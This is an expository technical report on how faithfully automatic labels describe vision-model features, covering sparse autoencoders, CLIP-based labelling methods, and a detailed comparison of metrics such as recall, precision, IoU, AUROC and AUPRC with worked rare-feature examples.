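# How faithful automatically generated labels are to the features of vision models

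## What a feature label claims

A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input, for example to sort them into classes or match them with captions. The network turns each image into a series of long lists of numbers. Much interpretability research (the study of what neural networks compute internally) tries to find out what single numbers in those lists respond to. Researchers usually describe this in a few words, such as "table lamp" or "striped fur", which are called the number's label. They once wrote labels by hand, after looking at the images on which a number was largest. That became impractical when they began to extract tens of thousands of such numbers from one model, and software now writes most of the labels. How often these labels are correct depends on what counts as a correct label, and defining that requires some technical terms.

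### From an image to a list of features

A vision model's encoder turns an image into vectors. Most encoders in this literature are vision transformers, which cut the image into a grid of square patches and compute one vector for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into 16-pixel squares, gives 196 patch vectors. Many transformers also compute an extra vector, the CLS token, that represents the whole image. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) use the CLS token as the whole-image vector when the encoder supplies one, and the average of the patch vectors otherwise.

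Each entry of such a vector is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to two or more unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more distinct things than it has neurons. It gives each thing a direction in the vector space, and these directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. A single neuron then takes part in many of the directions, so its activation reflects a mixture of the things they represent.

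A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixture. It is a small network, trained after the encoder and separately from it, that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, write it in two lines:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

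x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the encoder's vector, with d entries. W_enc is a matrix with n rows and d columns, where n is much larger than d, and b_enc is a list of n offsets. ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so f(x) is a list of n numbers that are zero or positive, and after training most of them are zero. The second line uses f(x) to compute x̂, the rebuilt version of x. W_dec has d rows and n columns, each column is one direction in the encoder's space, and b_dec is a vector of d offsets. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the entries of f(x). Every active entry increases the penalty. Other designs fix the number of active entries. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, keep the 64 largest entries out of 30,000.

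A feature is one entry of this list. Feature k has an activation on each input, f_k(x), and a direction, column k of W_dec. If the SAE works on patches, a feature's activation on a whole image can be its highest activation on any patch, as in Chiaburu and colleagues' work.

The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and does not refer to meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that conditions of this kind may be necessary for features that people can understand, but are not sufficient. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, also list among the known faults of SAEs that a general feature can have blind spots, which more specialised features cover. For example, an SAE could contain a feature that responds to dogs but stays at zero for poodles because another feature responds to them,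 so the natural label, "dog", would be slightly wrong.

One more piece of machinery is needed, because labels are words and features are not. CLIP is a model with two encoders, one for images and one for texts, trained together on pairs of images and texts so that an image and its own text receive similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image vector x and the text vector t:

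similarity(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

CLIP maps images and texts into one space, so software can compare any phrase with any image, or with the average embedding of a set of images. The result is a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. This method also works for features of other encoders. DINOv2 learned from images alone and has no text encoder, but CLIP can encode the images that activate a DINOv2 feature.

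### How one feature gets its label

Automatic labelling is older than either CLIP or vision SAEs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled the neurons of convolutional networks using Broden, a data set in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they kept the image regions in its top 0.5% of activations, measured their overlap with the regions marked for each of 1,197 concepts, and used the best-matching concept as the label if the overlap passed a low threshold. When they randomly rotated the space of one layer, which preserves its information, single axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. So neurons, even polysemantic ones, are better places to look for concepts than arbitrary directions. As Bau and colleagues acknowledged, the main limit is that the method cannot identify a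 neuron's response to something absent from Broden.

Later methods dropped the pixel annotations but kept most of the procedure. Feature 5581, which Dreyer and colleagues found in a CLIP image encoder with their SAE, illustrates this procedure.

Labelling starts with a probing set, a collection of images on which to record the feature's activation. In this case, the set consists of photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web images. The labeller, which may be a retrieval procedure or a model that writes text, works from the images with the highest activation, here the top 20. Dreyer and colleagues use retrieval. A second, smaller CLIP model turns the top images into vectors. The procedure averages these vectors and compares the average with the text vector of every class name in ImageNet-21k, a large catalogue of object categories. It then subtracts the similarity to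 an empty text and uses the highest-scoring name as the label.

The procedure always has a highest-scoring name, even when no name fits. For feature 5581, that name had a poor score. The researchers could see that the feature's top images were photographs with watermarks, but the class names did not capture this.

The last step is to score the label. In this example, the similarity used to select the name is also the only measure of its quality. Other methods check the label against the feature's activations. Chiaburu and colleagues have a language model use the label to predict the activations on images that were not used to write the label.

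### An approximation of a function

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines feature labels precisely enough to test them. A feature is a function from inputs to activations, x → f_k(x), and a label is a human-readable approximation of that function. The label gives a second function on the same inputs, equal to 1 where the words are true of the image and 0 where they are not (or, with several human raters, the share who say the words are true). The label is faithful to the extent that the two functions vary together.

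A feature label has to be true of the images that activate the feature and false of the images that do not. A labeller that sees only the top-activating images has evidence about whether the label holds where the feature is strongly active, but none about images on which the feature is weakly active or inactive.

Choosing images by their subject can also produce a misleading label. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in a CLIP encoder that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched an SAE of DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a feature that fired on the same Brazilian pictures. However, the ImageNet images that activate the DINOv2 feature most strongly show lamps. A label is always an approximation over some range of inputs, and the label "Brazil" would be based only on a handful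 of pictures picked for their subject.

Klotz and colleagues point out that a label can agree with a feature's activations across a large probing set and still be wrong. A feature may correlate with a concept because the two share a background, or because the concept usually appears alongside whatever the feature responds to. If bird feeders appear in most photographs of hummingbirds, a bird-feeder feature will look much like a hummingbird feature. Telling them apart requires images of hummingbirds without feeders, or pairs of photographs that are identical except that the feeder has been removed from one. Klotz and colleagues build pairs of the second kind, which differ in exactly one attribute, and check whether the activation changes in the right direction.

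All of this concerns what activates the feature, and a label can be correct about that without establishing how the feature affects the model's output. Stevens and colleagues test effects on output by intervention. They change one entry of f(x), rebuild the vector with the changed entry, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the model on the result. Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much the similarity between an image and a text would fall if one feature's activation were zero. When they ranked features by activation strength alone, the ranking predicted effects on the output poorly. In the two largest CLIP models they tested, some of the most active features appeared to contribute nothing to the output or to reduce it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects to *Network Dissection* on the same grounds, because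 overlap between a neuron and a concept does not show whether removing the neuron would change how the network handles that concept.

In practice people want both claims. Dreyer and colleagues found that features for a red or pink background hue influenced a skin-lesion classifier built on CLIP vectors. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. This showed that redness mattered to the classifier. They knew to test redness because someone had correctly identified what the features responded to.

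### Too broad, too narrow, or about something else

Suppose a probing set has 10,000 images, 100 of which carry a watermark, and a feature is active on exactly those 100. "Watermark" is then a perfect label for the feature. These numbers are invented, and real features are never this clean.

"Text" is too broad because it is true of all 100 active images but also of several hundred street signs, book covers and shop fronts on which the feature is inactive. "Chinese watermark" is too narrow if only 40 of the 100 watermarks are in Chinese. The feature is active wherever that label holds, but the label leaves 60 active images unexplained. "Product photo" names a different concept that overlaps with watermarks, since web shops often put them on pictures of their goods. It may be true of 70 of the 100 images, but it also covers a great many product pictures without a watermark and misses the 30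 watermarked landscapes. "Watermark", "text" and "product photo" might all be true of each of the 20 strongest images. Scores differ in which of these errors they detect, and some common scores miss one kind of error entirely.

"Product photo" is a plausible mistake because watermarks are spread very unevenly over ImageNet's classes. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes a neuron that responds to text in or over images, and the 500 images that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes. A labeller would see that images like these share both the overlaid text and the sort of object underneath, and captions usually mention the object.

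The difference matters because watermarks are a known spurious cue, something a model relies on that has no real connection to the class. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) overlaid random strings of characters on 998 ImageNet images and measured how well each output of 20 popular networks separated the marked copies from the originals. Nearly all the networks had outputs sensitive to Chinese characters, including 285 of the 1,000 classes in GoogLeNet. Among the affected classes were "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have nothing to do with writing. The classes most sensitive to Latin characters included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a fair clue. A label that is merely too broad therefore does harm, because an auditor who reads "text" cannot tell a legitimate text detector from one that responds to Chinese watermarks.

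Labels matter most when people use them to search. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, let a user type a phrase and retrieve the neurons whose top-activating images lie closest to it in CLIP's space. Typing "watermark" retrieved watermark neurons in an ImageNet classifier, which earlier researchers had found more or less by chance. But the automatic labelling assigned no label to neuron 800 of an intermediate layer in the same classifier, because the neuron's top images matched none of the predefined labels better than they matched an empty text. The researchers inspected it by hand and found watermarks again, this time contributing to the class "ox".

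Neuron 800 was relatively easy to catch because SemanticLens leaves a neuron unlabelled when no phrase fits, and someone can then look through the unlabelled neurons. *From What to How* similarly flags features that are strongly active but poorly matched by any label, which is how feature 5581 was found. Neither method would flag a watermark feature that closely matched the label "product photo". A search of the labels for "watermark" would also miss it, and someone reading through the features behind "carton" would see nothing odd about product photos there.

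More recent methods automate even more of the work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically finds spurious cues in a vision transformer by looking for features that a class depends on heavily but that rarely occur with it. It reports "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. The method flags features using connection weights and co-occurrence counts, so a wrong label would not change which features it flags. But people act on the label. Someone might collect pictures of freight cars without graffiti, for instance, and if the feature responds to rust instead, the new pictures will not help.

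## Measuring whether a label matches a feature's activations

A label can be treated as a function of the image, like the feature it describes. Scoring the label then means comparing two lists of numbers. In NeuronEval, Oikarinen and colleagues' version of this comparison, the first list is the activation vector, the feature's activation on each image of a probing set. The second is the concept vector, the probability that the label is true of each image. A metric then reduces the two lists to a single score. Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote the scoring methods of 19 earlier studies in these terms.

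The concept vector can come from a data set's annotations, or from a person or model that judges each image. A model can also generate images from the label, with the prompt serving as the annotation. The vector's entries can stand for pixels instead of whole images, as in *Network Dissection*. The images used for scoring should differ from those the labeller saw, because a label written to fit 20 images will usually fit them whether or not it fits others.

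### The metrics

Many metrics need yes-or-no values. Oikarinen and colleagues count a neuron as active on the images in some top share of its activations, such as the highest 5%, and they round each entry of the concept vector to 0 or 1. For an SAE feature, any activation above zero is a natural cut-off. Each image then falls into one of four groups:

- TP (true positive): the feature is active and the label is true.
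- FP (false positive): the label is true but the feature is inactive.
- FN (false negative): the feature is active but the label is false.
- TN (true negative): the feature is inactive and the label is false.

Four common metrics are ratios of these counts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the feature. Intersection over union (IoU) and F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, both fall when more activating images don't fit the label or more images that fit it don't activate the feature. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank labels in the same order.

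Which measure is called "recall" and which "precision" depends on a convention. Oikarinen and colleagues treat activation as the target and the label as the prediction, as if someone were using the label to guess where the feature would be active. One can just as well treat the feature as a detector for whatever the label names, which swaps false positives with false negatives and recall with precision. Zhou and colleagues, who asked people in 2015 whether a neuron's top images fitted a label, used the detector convention and reported as precision what NeuronEval calls recall. Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check the formula as well as the name.

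Other metrics use the graded activations. Pearson correlation measures whether the two lists rise and fall together:

correlation = mean of [(a − mean a) × (c − mean c)] / (SD of a × SD of c)

where a is the activation vector, c the concept vector and SD the standard deviation. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. Mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on images where the label is true, minus the average where it is false.

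AUROC is the chance that a random positive image ranks above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. This report uses two versions. The activity-positive version treats images on which the feature is active as positives and ranks all images by their values in the concept vector. The label-positive version treats images where the label is true as positives and ranks all images by the feature's activation. Papers often call either version "AUC".

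AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is computed by lowering a threshold step by step, starting with the images that have the highest values in the concept vector. Each step adds the current precision multiplied by the recall gained. The label-positive version of AUPRC ranks images by activation instead.

### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference between recall and precision with an invented neuron that is active on images of two dogs and a cat, and inactive on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The correct label is therefore "pet".

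| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it is true of all three active images, and recall does not depend on the three inactive ones. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because they are never true of an inactive image. IoU is the only measure that equals 1 for "pet" and for no other label.

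With half of the images active, even a crude metric would notice most mistakes. SAE features are usually far rarer than that.

### A feature active on one image in a thousand

Suppose a feature is active on 50 of 50,000 images and zero on the rest. A broad label is true of 1,000 images, including all 50 active ones. That gives 50 true positives, 950 false positives, no false negatives and 49,000 true negatives. Recall is 50/50 = 1, and precision and IoU are both 50/1,000 = 0.05.

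The activity-positive AUROC compares a random active image with a random inactive one. The label is true of the active image, so the comparison counts as a win if the label is false of the inactive image and as half a win if it is true of both. The label is false of 49,000 of the 49,950 inactive images and true of the other 950. The AUROC is therefore (49,000 + 475) / 49,950, or 0.99, which is almost perfect even though the feature is inactive on 19 of every 20 images the label covers.

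The label-positive AUROC is very different. Of the 1,000 images where the label is true, 50 have a positive activation, so they rank above every image where the label is false. The other 950 have an activation of zero, as do all the images where the label is false, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (50 + 475) / 1,000 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 of a random label.

A narrow label that is true of only 5 of the 50 active images and of nothing else has a recall of 5/50 = 0.1 and a precision of 5/5 = 1. Its activity-positive AUROC is (5 + 22.5) / 50 = 0.55, because 5 active images rank above all the inactive ones and the other 45 tie with them. In the label-positive AUROC, the 5 images rank above all 49,950 inactive ones. Even if they ranked below all 45 other active images, the score would be 49,950/49,995, which is above 0.999.

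The table adds the remaining metrics, under the simplifying assumption that the feature's activation is exactly 1 on each of its 50 images.

| Metric | Exact label (50 images) | Broad label (1,000) | Narrow label (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Correlation, cosine | 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AUPRC, activity positive | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
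| AUROC, activity positive | 1 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, label positive | 1 | 0.525 | above 0.999 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.05 | above 0.999 |
| Accuracy, (TP + TN) / all | 1 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

The two AUROCs swap because one includes only recall and the other only precision. With yes-or-no values, the activity-positive AUROC is the average of recall and the share of inactive images for which the label is false. For a rare feature, that share is close to 1 under almost any label, so only recall makes a difference. The label-positive AUROC is the average of precision and the share of images for which the label is false that leave the feature inactive, which is also close to 1. Accuracy is even less informative, since a label that is true of no image would score 0.999 for a feature active on one image in 1,000.

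### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues designed a test for metrics based on each of the two errors. Both tests start from a neuron and its correct concept vector. The missing-labels test makes the label too narrow by deleting each positive entry with probability one half. The extra-labels test makes the label too broad by marking random other images as positive until the number of positives has roughly doubled. A usable metric should give the damaged label a lower score than the correct one. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001.

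They ran the tests in eight settings. Six used vision models trained on objects, scenes or birds, and two used the language model GPT-2. They also simulated ideal neurons that perfectly match a concept, for concepts that appear in anywhere from about one image in two to one in 10,000. To pass, a metric's score had to fall more than 90% of the time in both tests, on both real and simulated neurons. The figures for real neurons, averaged over the eight settings, were as follows.

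| Metric | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC, activity positive | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUROC, activity positive | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
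| AUROC, label positive | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |

Of the 18 metrics in the study, only the first five in the table passed. Oikarinen and colleagues give the passing threshold on their project page as 90% in each setting, but in the detailed results only correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 90% in every setting. On the output neurons of a scene classifier, for example, deleting labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons, and AUPRC for 84%.

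Adding labels cannot lower recall, since every active image that had the label still has it. Removing labels at random does not change precision on average, so precision falls about half the time by chance. The AUROCs and MAD fail when features are rarely active. If a feature is active on 0.1% of images, doubling the number of images with its label wrongly marks only about 0.1% of the inactive images. This lowers the activity-positive AUROC by about 0.0005, which is too little to count. For a feature active on 10% of images, the same change lowers it by more than 0.05. Accuracy and Spearman correlation depend mostly on the large majority of images where the label is absent and the feature is inactive.

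"Top-and-random" sampling draws half of the sample from the strongest activations and half from the whole probing set. Correlation, which passes on the full set, fails on this sample. This matters because the method is common, especially when a language model predicts activations from the label and each prediction costs money. In the example above, a scorer that draws 25 active images and 25 random ones has about a 62% chance of missing all 950 images where the broad label is wrong, in which case that label looks as good as the exact one. Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling the top images is harmless if the calculation corrects for it, for example by weighting each image.

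Random changes to a label may not resemble real labeling errors, since broadening "dog" to "animal" adds other animals rather than random pictures. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The same five metrics passed, but some failing metrics did noticeably better. For example, the activity-positive AUROC fell for 52% of neurons when a real broader category replaced the label, compared with 17% when the label was broadened at random.

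Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to imbalance between positive and negative cases, and they describe AUPRC as a metric designed for imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general belief that AUPRC is better for such data in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUROC gives every false positive the same weight, whereas AUPRC divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of all cases that score above it. They argue that the better metric depends on which mistakes matter most, not just on how rare the positive cases are.

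This changes the reason for using AUPRC more than the decision to use it. The broad label's 950 false positives are 1.9% of the inactive images but 95% of the images the label covers. The 95% matters to someone who sees a feature labeled "text" and expects text to activate it, and AUPRC depends on that figure.

Recall has remained popular partly because it takes less work to measure. In the example, a person measuring recall needs to look at only 50 images, while measuring precision means finding out which of the other 49,950 images the label is true of. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that had used a passing metric. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the same bias in work on language models. Researchers who separated precision from recall found that scores depended disproportionately on recall, so broad labels scored well even when they were inaccurate.

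Metrics that fail a test on their own can be useful when combined. F1 combines recall, which fails one test, with precision, which fails the other. The harmonic mean of the two AUROCs also passed the simulated tests. In the rare-feature example, this mean is about 0.69 for the broad label, 0.71 for the narrow label and 1 for the exact label.

### Neurons whose meaning is known

The sanity tests check whether a score moves in the right direction, but not whether it picks the right label from a list of candidates. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known purpose, such as the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, each trained to respond to one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label, more than a million pairs, and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. They summarised the results with AUPRC, this time applied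 to the ranking of pairs. A value of 1 means that every correct pair outranks every incorrect one, and random scores give a value near 0.

Correlation averaged 0.88 over ten settings, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), F1 and IoU (both 0.81), and precision (0.80). The activity-positive AUROC averaged 0.77, MAD 0.70, recall 0.67, and correlation on a top-and-random sample 0.66. Spearman correlation was almost useless, averaging 0.09.

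Some metrics' scores vary widely with the list of candidate labels, which these averages don't show. When the candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recall scored 0.9989 on a vision transformer and nearly every other metric did about as well. Adding 400 broader categories, with a unit for each, lowered recall to 0.08 and MAD to 0.19, while correlation stayed at 0.94 and IoU at 0.88. ImageNet classes are of similar size and rarely overlap, so a list of only these classes contains no label that is too broad or too narrow. A labelling method that looks accurate on such a list may do much worse with free text, where "dog", "pet" and "animal" are all available.

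The source of the concept vector mattered too. In the test that included the 400 broader categories, the researchers replaced ImageNet's annotations with estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does. Correlation's score fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and the best metric, AUPRC, scored only 0.75. So SigLIP's errors lowered correlation's score by far more than the passing metrics differed from one another when the test used ImageNet's annotations.

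### Limits of a passing metric

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their sanity tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, cosine similarity passes both tests but depends on a neuron's average activation. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons trained to detect attributes of birds, cosine similarity's score for finding the right labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' scores did not change. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so it has no functional importance. The researchers therefore recommend correlation instead. The problem should be smaller for SAE features, which are zero when inactive.

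The test on known units is also less general than it looks, despite its size, because output neurons are trained to match a concept and most neurons and features that need labels are not. Even a trained unit may not have learned its concept well. One of the ten settings used bird-attribute detectors, trained on top of CLIP, that were about 90% accurate. The best metric there, correlation, scored only 0.47. Some of the "incorrect" labels in that setting may have described the detectors better than the official ones.

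For rare features there is the further problem of sample size. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the probing set as a random sample and calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value. For accuracy, recall, precision and IoU, the error stays below

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m is the number of images that the metric actually uses. Accuracy uses the whole probing set, recall only the active images, precision only those where the label is true, and IoU those where either holds.

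In the example with 50,000 images, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.006 for accuracy and 0.19 for recall, which is estimated from the 50 active images. For the precision of the narrow label, which is estimated from 5 images, the bound is 0.61, which guarantees very little. When the best of many candidate labels is chosen, some will score well by luck, so Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, this raises the bound for recall to 0.33. These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is smaller. Lowering the recall bound for a single label to 0.05 would take about 740 active images, or a probing set of about 740,000 images.

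Yan and colleagues found in simulations that accuracy converges to its true value faster than the other four metrics they compared, for both common and rare concepts. But accuracy fails both sanity tests, so a stable score can still be uninformative.

No metric can distinguish between two concepts that always occur together in the probing set, as hummingbirds and bird feeders might, because their concept vectors are identical.

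### Several scores instead of one

A low IoU shows that a label is poor but not in what way. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) splits label quality into four measures. It applies them to language models, whose inputs are text, but three of the measures compare a label with activations in ways that would also make sense for images.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to generate inputs that activate the feature. A language model writes texts that match the label, and the score compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. Responsiveness uses only natural texts, taken from the feature's highest activations and from lower levels. A language model rates each text as not, partly or clearly expressing the label, and the calculation leaves out the middle group. Both scores are |2 × AUROC − 1|, with texts that match the label as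 the positives. Purity is the AUPRC on the texts rated for responsiveness, with the same positives, so it falls when texts without the labelled content also activate the feature strongly.

The fourth measure, which Puri and colleagues call faithfulness, concerns the model's output and not what activates the feature. They strengthen, weaken or reverse the feature's activation while the model writes, and they record the largest increase in the share of outputs that contain the labelled content:

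faithfulness = max(highest share − share with the feature at zero, 0) / (1 − share with the feature at zero)

One example is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", which an automatic method labelled "belt". The label's clarity was low because texts written about belts did not activate the feature. Its responsiveness and purity were high because it was still close to the content of the natural texts that activated the feature strongly. Another feature responded to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, and its label scored low on clarity and purity.

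Neurons and SAE features also differed in a way that a single score could have hidden. In one layer of the language model Gemma 2, labels for neurons had an average clarity of 0.67 and a purity of 0.61. For SAE features from the same layer, clarity was 0.57 and purity 0.69. The SAE features responded to fewer unrelated things, but they were harder to describe precisely enough to produce new examples that activated them. With an SAE of 65,000 features instead of 16,000, clarity fell to 0.46. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so a short description is more likely to miss the exact concept.

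They also examined published labels for the neurons of a Llama model. The labels' creators had selected them for high simulation scores, meaning that a model could predict a neuron's activations from its label. Many of these labels had low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity.

All three activation measures in FADE treat the label as the positive case, so they share some of the weaknesses of the label-positive AUROC. If the narrow label from the earlier example covered the 5 strongest of the 50 active images, responsiveness and purity, calculated on the full set, would both be 1. This error is likely because labellers usually work from the strongest images. Clarity would not detect it either if new images made from the label also activated the feature. Detecting it requires measuring the share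 of the other 45 images for which the label is true, as recall does.

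## Labels chosen by matching images to text with CLIP

The simplest labellers choose the word from a fixed list that CLIP places closest to the feature. This requires no annotated images and very little time. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labelled the neurons in five layers of a convolutional network in under four minutes, while *Network Dissection* took more than four hours on the same hardware.

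A word can be chosen for a feature either from the images that activate the feature or by comparing the feature's direction with the words' text vectors, without using images.

### Through the activating images

CLIP-Dissect needs a network, a probing set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP encodes every image and word as a vector, and the method fills a table with one row per image and one column per word. Each entry is the dot product of the image and word vectors, so each column estimates how well one word fits each image. The method then records a neuron's activation on each image, averaged over positions in the image, and labels the neuron with the word whose column best matches these activations.

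Cosine similarity works badly for comparing a neuron's activations on a set of images with CLIP's scores for how well a label matches each image. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as candidates, and it picked the right name for only 15.9% of the neurons. They suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Another reason may be that adding a constant to every score changes the cosine similarity, and CLIP tends to give even unrelated images and words a positive score.

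Their preferred function, SoftWPMI, is a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information. It begins by turning each row of the table into probabilities:

p(t | x) = exp(10 · P[x, t]) / Σ_u exp(10 · P[x, u])

This is the probability that CLIP would give to word t if it had to classify image x using the whole list. The next step measures how well the word fits the strongest images of neuron k:

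fit_k(t) = Π_x [1 − w_k(x) · (1 − p(t | x))]

The weight w_k(x) is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falls steadily to 0.97 for the 100th image, and is 0 for all others. An image with weight 0 multiplies the product by 1 and so has no effect. If the word does not fit the top image at all, that image multiplies the product by 0.002, and the 100th image would multiply it by 0.03. The weights therefore limit the damage that one stray image can do. In the original WPMI, all selected images have a weight of 1, and a single image with a probability near zero can rule out a word. The final score is

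score_k(t) = log fit_k(t) − log [average of fit_j(t) over all neurons j in the layer]

The second term penalises words that fit every neuron.

SoftWPMI gave 95.0% of the output neurons the right name, compared with 87.0% for WPMI. In a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58% of the 267 output neurons whose class appeared in Broden. *Network Dissection* correctly named 44% of them, even though it used Broden's annotations and CLIP-Dissect did not.

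The 95% was measured under very favourable conditions. Each neuron had been trained to detect one class, the name of that class was on the list, and the probing images came from ImageNet. When the probing images were small photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other categories, accuracy fell to 46.2%. The choice of candidate words also mattered. The 20,000 common words do not include every class name, so Oikarinen and Weng used a sentence encoder to measure how similar each label was to the true name. The average similarity was 0.97 with the class names as candidates, 0.53 with the common words, and 0.42 with a list of only 3,000 words.

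Neurons inside the network have no known correct label to compare with, so two raters looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each of 500 randomly chosen neurons and judged whether the label matched them. The average score was 0.655, counting "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, and layer averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.82. These ratings do not measure precision, and they cover only the most strongly activating images. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, labels for objects and scenes usually fitted the top 0.1% of images, but images in the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label.

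CLIP-Dissect can also find a correct label that describes none of the probing images. When probed with CIFAR-100 photographs, which include no birds, it correctly named 22 of 59 output neurons for bird species. It identified the neuron for little blue herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This ability is hard to use on a neuron whose purpose is unknown, because the probing set contains no herons with which to test a label like "little blue heron".

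### Through the feature's direction

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, skip the images. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the output vectors of a CLIP image encoder and compared each feature's direction with the text vectors of the same 20,000 common words:

label of feature k = the word t with the highest cos(d_k, T(t))

Here d_k is column k of W_dec, and T(t) is CLIP's text vector for the word t. In their SAE, if only feature k were active, the decoder would output a vector in the same direction as d_k. The method therefore finds the word that best matches a hypothetical image containing only this feature.

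This only works where image vectors and text vectors share a space. In the transformer versions of CLIP, the image encoder ends with

x = LayerNorm(h) W_proj

where h is the CLS token after the last transformer block. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries and rescales the result, and the matrix W_proj then maps it into the space that contains the text vectors. Training compares images with texts only after this step. Nothing in training aligns the entries of a middle-layer vector with those of a text vector, and the two may not even have the same number of entries.

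If an SAE is trained on h, a feature can be labeled by applying LayerNorm and W_proj to its direction and finding the nearest word. This is a version of the logit lens, a technique developed for language models. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this method treats the feature as the only active one and ignores how strongly it is active. No fixed matrix can translate directions from earlier layers into the text space, because the remaining transformer blocks change the vector in ways that depend on the rest of the image. Features from those layers have to be labeled using images, as DINOv2's features are.

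A name based on a feature's direction describes what the feature adds to the rebuilt vector when it is active. It may not describe which images activate the feature, because that depends on the encoder weights W_enc, which this method never uses. The direction and the encoder weights are usually related, since training adjusts both to rebuild the same vectors, but a feature can still be active on images that don't match its name. Rao and colleagues show a feature named "plane" that was active on a picture of an airport terminal, and they attribute such cases to correlations that CLIP has learned.

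Twenty-two people rated 15 SAE features and 9 of the encoder's own neurons, using 12 strongly activating images for each. They found the images more consistent and the names more accurate for the SAE features. Consistency declined as the similarity between direction and name fell. The study is small, and it cannot separate the effect of the features from that of the naming method, because the neurons' names came from a different method, CLIP-Dissect.

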